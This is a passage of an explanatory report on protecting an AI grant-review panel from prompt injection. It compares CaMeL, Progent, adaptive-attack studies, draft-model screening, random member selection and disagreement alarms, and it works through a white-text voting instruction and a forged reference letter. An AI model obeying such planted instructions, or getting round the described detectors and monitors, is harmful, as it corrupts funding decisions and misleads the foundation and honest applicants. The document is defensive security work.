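Agents that can send email or move money need another kind of protection. In one approach, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, while another reads untrusted text but can't take any action. An ordinary program passes information between them and enforces the rules. CaMeL, a system built this way, also tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it before acting.

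According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking jobs. An undefended agent completed 84%. No injection of the kinds CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, but the system processed almost three times as much text.

Progent, a simpler system, checks each action against a list of what the agent may do. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company developing this kind of tool, tested it independently with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table shows their averages over three applications and three runs.

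| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, attack adapted to it | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The defence blocked most attacks, but the agent lost about two-fifths of its usefulness and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In one of the three applications, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the evidence comes from the other two. In those, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 39% to 6%, and the adapted attack succeeded 4% of the time on average. The adapted attack disguised the harmful action as routine to mislead the model that writes Progent's rules. The disguise probably also made the agent less likely to carry out the action, so the test doesn't show how well Progent would work against a better attack.

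These systems would stop a hostile application from making a reviewing agent edit the grants database or email another applicant's file, but they wouldn't protect the agent's vote. A reviewer has to form an opinion from untrusted text, and a vote to fund is a permitted action even if the text has manipulated that opinion. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes misleading summaries from the attacks its system prevents.

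The foundation could still narrow what reaches the voting members. One agent could read the project description and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the number of participants, the length of the study and the equipment requested. The voting members would see only the form. A hostile passage could make that agent enter false values, but its arguments and instructions wouldn't reach the voting members. They would also miss anything important that didn't fit the form, including much of what makes a proposal original.

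### Defences against attackers who adapt

Tests with a fixed list of attacks can make a weak defence look strong. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

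Two methods that help a model tell its real task from untrusted text let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. A model trained to resist injection let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Detectors placed in front of the model did little better, with the most resistant one letting 71% through, and combining several of them didn't solve the problem. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including a subset on which an automated search had a 69% success rate.

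The attackers had large computing budgets and, in some tests, could see a detector's confidence score after each try. An applicant who submits once a year has neither advantage, unless the foundation uses a defence that anyone can download and practise on. None of the 12 defences produced a separate answer from each document or kept untrusted text away from the component that takes actions, so the results don't show that those designs fail.

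Later tests mostly support the same conclusion. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested three of the same defences on a small Qwen model and found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time on 40 cases selected for being vulnerable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When an ordinary program checked the model's replies for secrets, none leaked in 15,000 attacks.

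That program's task was easier than checking a grant panel's decisions would be. It could search for known secrets, whereas a vote to fund looks the same whether or not an attacker caused it. The equivalent for grants is a program that checks something with a known right answer, such as whether the budget adds up.

Newer models are harder to attack but not immune. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Gemini 4 Argon to attack several models, and the most robust was Gemini 4 Argon itself. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the largest number allowed, so limiting attempts is still worthwhile.

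### Screening with small models

Transfer can also help the defender. If an attack on a large model tends to work on a small one too, the small model can serve as a warning system that needs little compute. The system in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) first sends each request to a "draft" model with as few as 125 million parameters. The draft model writes 20 replies, and a guard model labels each one safe or unsafe. The system blocks the request if more than 15% of the replies (at least four of the 20) are labelled unsafe.

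The screen can detect an attack even if it only sometimes makes the draft model produce unsafe text. Harmless requests almost never produced unsafe drafts, so even a few were a warning. The screen handled 98% of harmless requests correctly, the same as the guard model alone, and took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. Waiting for the large model's full answer and then checking it took from about nine seconds to over five minutes.

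Compared with a guard that reads only the request, the screen reduced missed attacks by an average of 57% for GCG, an automated search that adds strings of apparent nonsense, but by only 7.7% for AutoDAN, which evolves more readable text. AutoDAN's attacks were more closely tailored to the large model, and most of the measured transfer rates to small models were below 20%. The screen worked best against a kind of attack that, according to Angell, no longer works well on most models.

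As a rough calculation, if each of 20 drafts independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe, there is an 87% chance that three or fewer are unsafe, so the attack usually reaches the large model. That chance falls to 41% if each draft has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and to 11% if each has a 30% chance. An attack can also reach the large model because the small model is too weak to follow it and replies with harmless nonsense.

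An attacker who knows about the screen can look for text that works on the large model but not on the small one. Cai and colleagues didn't run such an attack, but they argue that it would be difficult because the models divide text into different units, which complicates a search that uses both models' internal calculations. A person or program that rewrites text and watches the replies doesn't need those calculations, and attackers of that kind broke the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

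A screen would make a mixed panel difficult for such an attacker, because the text would have to sway at least three different models without affecting the screening model. The 2026 competition gives some reason for optimism, since attacks that beat its most robust model often worked on weaker ones. But the grant panel would need a different test for its drafts, because a guard model can recognise instructions for a crime more easily than an undeserved vote.

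### Drawing members at random

If the foundation draws its five members from a larger pool after the application arrives, the applicant can't choose which three models to target. There seem to be no published tests of this method on AI panels, but the benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose the pool has 15 models and a text always sways five of them. The chance that at least three of those five end up on the panel is

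[C(5, 3) × C(10, 2) + C(5, 4) × C(10, 1) + C(5, 5)] / C(15, 5) = 501 / 3,003 ≈ 17%.

An attacker who knew the members of a fixed panel could succeed every time with a text that swayed only three of them. Against the random panel, such a text would succeed 2% of the time. A text that sways eight of the 15 models would succeed 57% of the time, and one that sways ten, 83%.

The draw has to stay the same if the applicant resubmits. Otherwise the applicant with a 17% chance could expect to win after about six submissions. The foundation also needs 15 models that are good enough to judge applications, and a pool that large will probably include weaker models than a hand-picked panel of five would. Applicants may object because two similar proposals could face panels with different tastes.

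Assigning sources to members at random takes fewer resources. The foundation could keep the same five members and draw lots to decide which one checks the publication list, which consults the database and which reads the project description. An applicant would then not know which member would read a given passage.

### Stopping when members disagree

*Beyond Pattern Matching* also lists disagreement between models as a signal that is hard to manipulate. An attacker has to sway nearly every panel member, rather than a bare majority, to avoid causing disagreement. The foundation could send any such disagreement to a grants officer.

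The drawback is that members also disagree about honest applications. Suppose each member is fooled by 10% of hostile texts and misjudges 10% of good applications, with a correlation of 0.2 between members' errors in both cases. The table uses the beta-binomial model and assumes that the officer always spots an attack.

| Rule for five members | Hostile texts that win funding | Good applications rejected or delayed |
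|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no stopping | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Stop if at least two members differ from the majority | 1.5% | 13% |
| Stop if any member differs from the majority | 0.3% | 31% |

The strictest rule cuts captures by a factor of 16, but the officer has to read nearly a third of the good applications.

Attackers can also exploit the alarm. Under the strictest rule, a rival can delay a competitor's grant by swaying a single member. Someone who submits dozens of applications designed to split the panel could leave the officer with more cases than they can read. If the foundation then decides the unread cases by majority vote, the attacker has disabled the alarm. If it rejects them when the deadline passes, it also turns down honest applicants whose cases were waiting for review.

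The foundation can limit the damage by capping submissions and treating a stop as a reason to look again, not as a vote against the applicant. The panel could also judge a stopped case several times, leaving out a different document each time. If the disagreement disappears when a particular document is left out, the officer can read that document first.

### A hidden instruction and a forged reference

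In this example, the grant panel needs three votes to fund an application that all five members would reject without an attack. In one attack, the project description contains white text that tells the reviewing agent to vote for funding. In another, the shared database holds a forged letter of reference in which a well-known scientist praises the applicant.

| Method | Hidden instruction | Forged reference |
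|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | No effect, because the text is in the application | Stops it if at most two members rely on the database |
| Separate views of the application | Stops it if at most two members read the project description | No effect if all members can look up the letter |
| Voting without discussion | Prevents swayed members from persuading others | Prevents swayed members from persuading others |
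| Limits on what members can do | Protects money and records but not votes | Protects money and records but not votes |
| One answer per document | Little effect if every member reads the application | Stops it if more genuine documents address the same claim |
| Provenance | Little effect, because the text really does come from the applicant | Stops it if the log shows who filed the letter |
| Draft-model screening | May catch it if the small model obeys the instruction | Unlikely to catch it |
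| Random selection of members | Helps if the text sways a minority of the pool | Helps little if most models believe the letter |
| Stopping on disagreement | Works if at least one member resists | Works only if at least one member doubts the letter |

The easiest remedy for the hidden instruction is a program that removes any text a person couldn't see on the page. The applicant can then put the instruction in visible text, where an officer might notice it. The main protection against that is showing the project description to only two members or reducing it to a form.

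The forged reference is harder to stop inside the panel, because even a careful member may have no reason to doubt it. The most reliable check is to ask the scientist whether they wrote it. An officer could do this for every application the panel wants to fund, which takes less time than reading every split case and also covers unanimous votes. The officer should take the telephone number from the university's directory, since the number on a forged letter may belong to the applicant.
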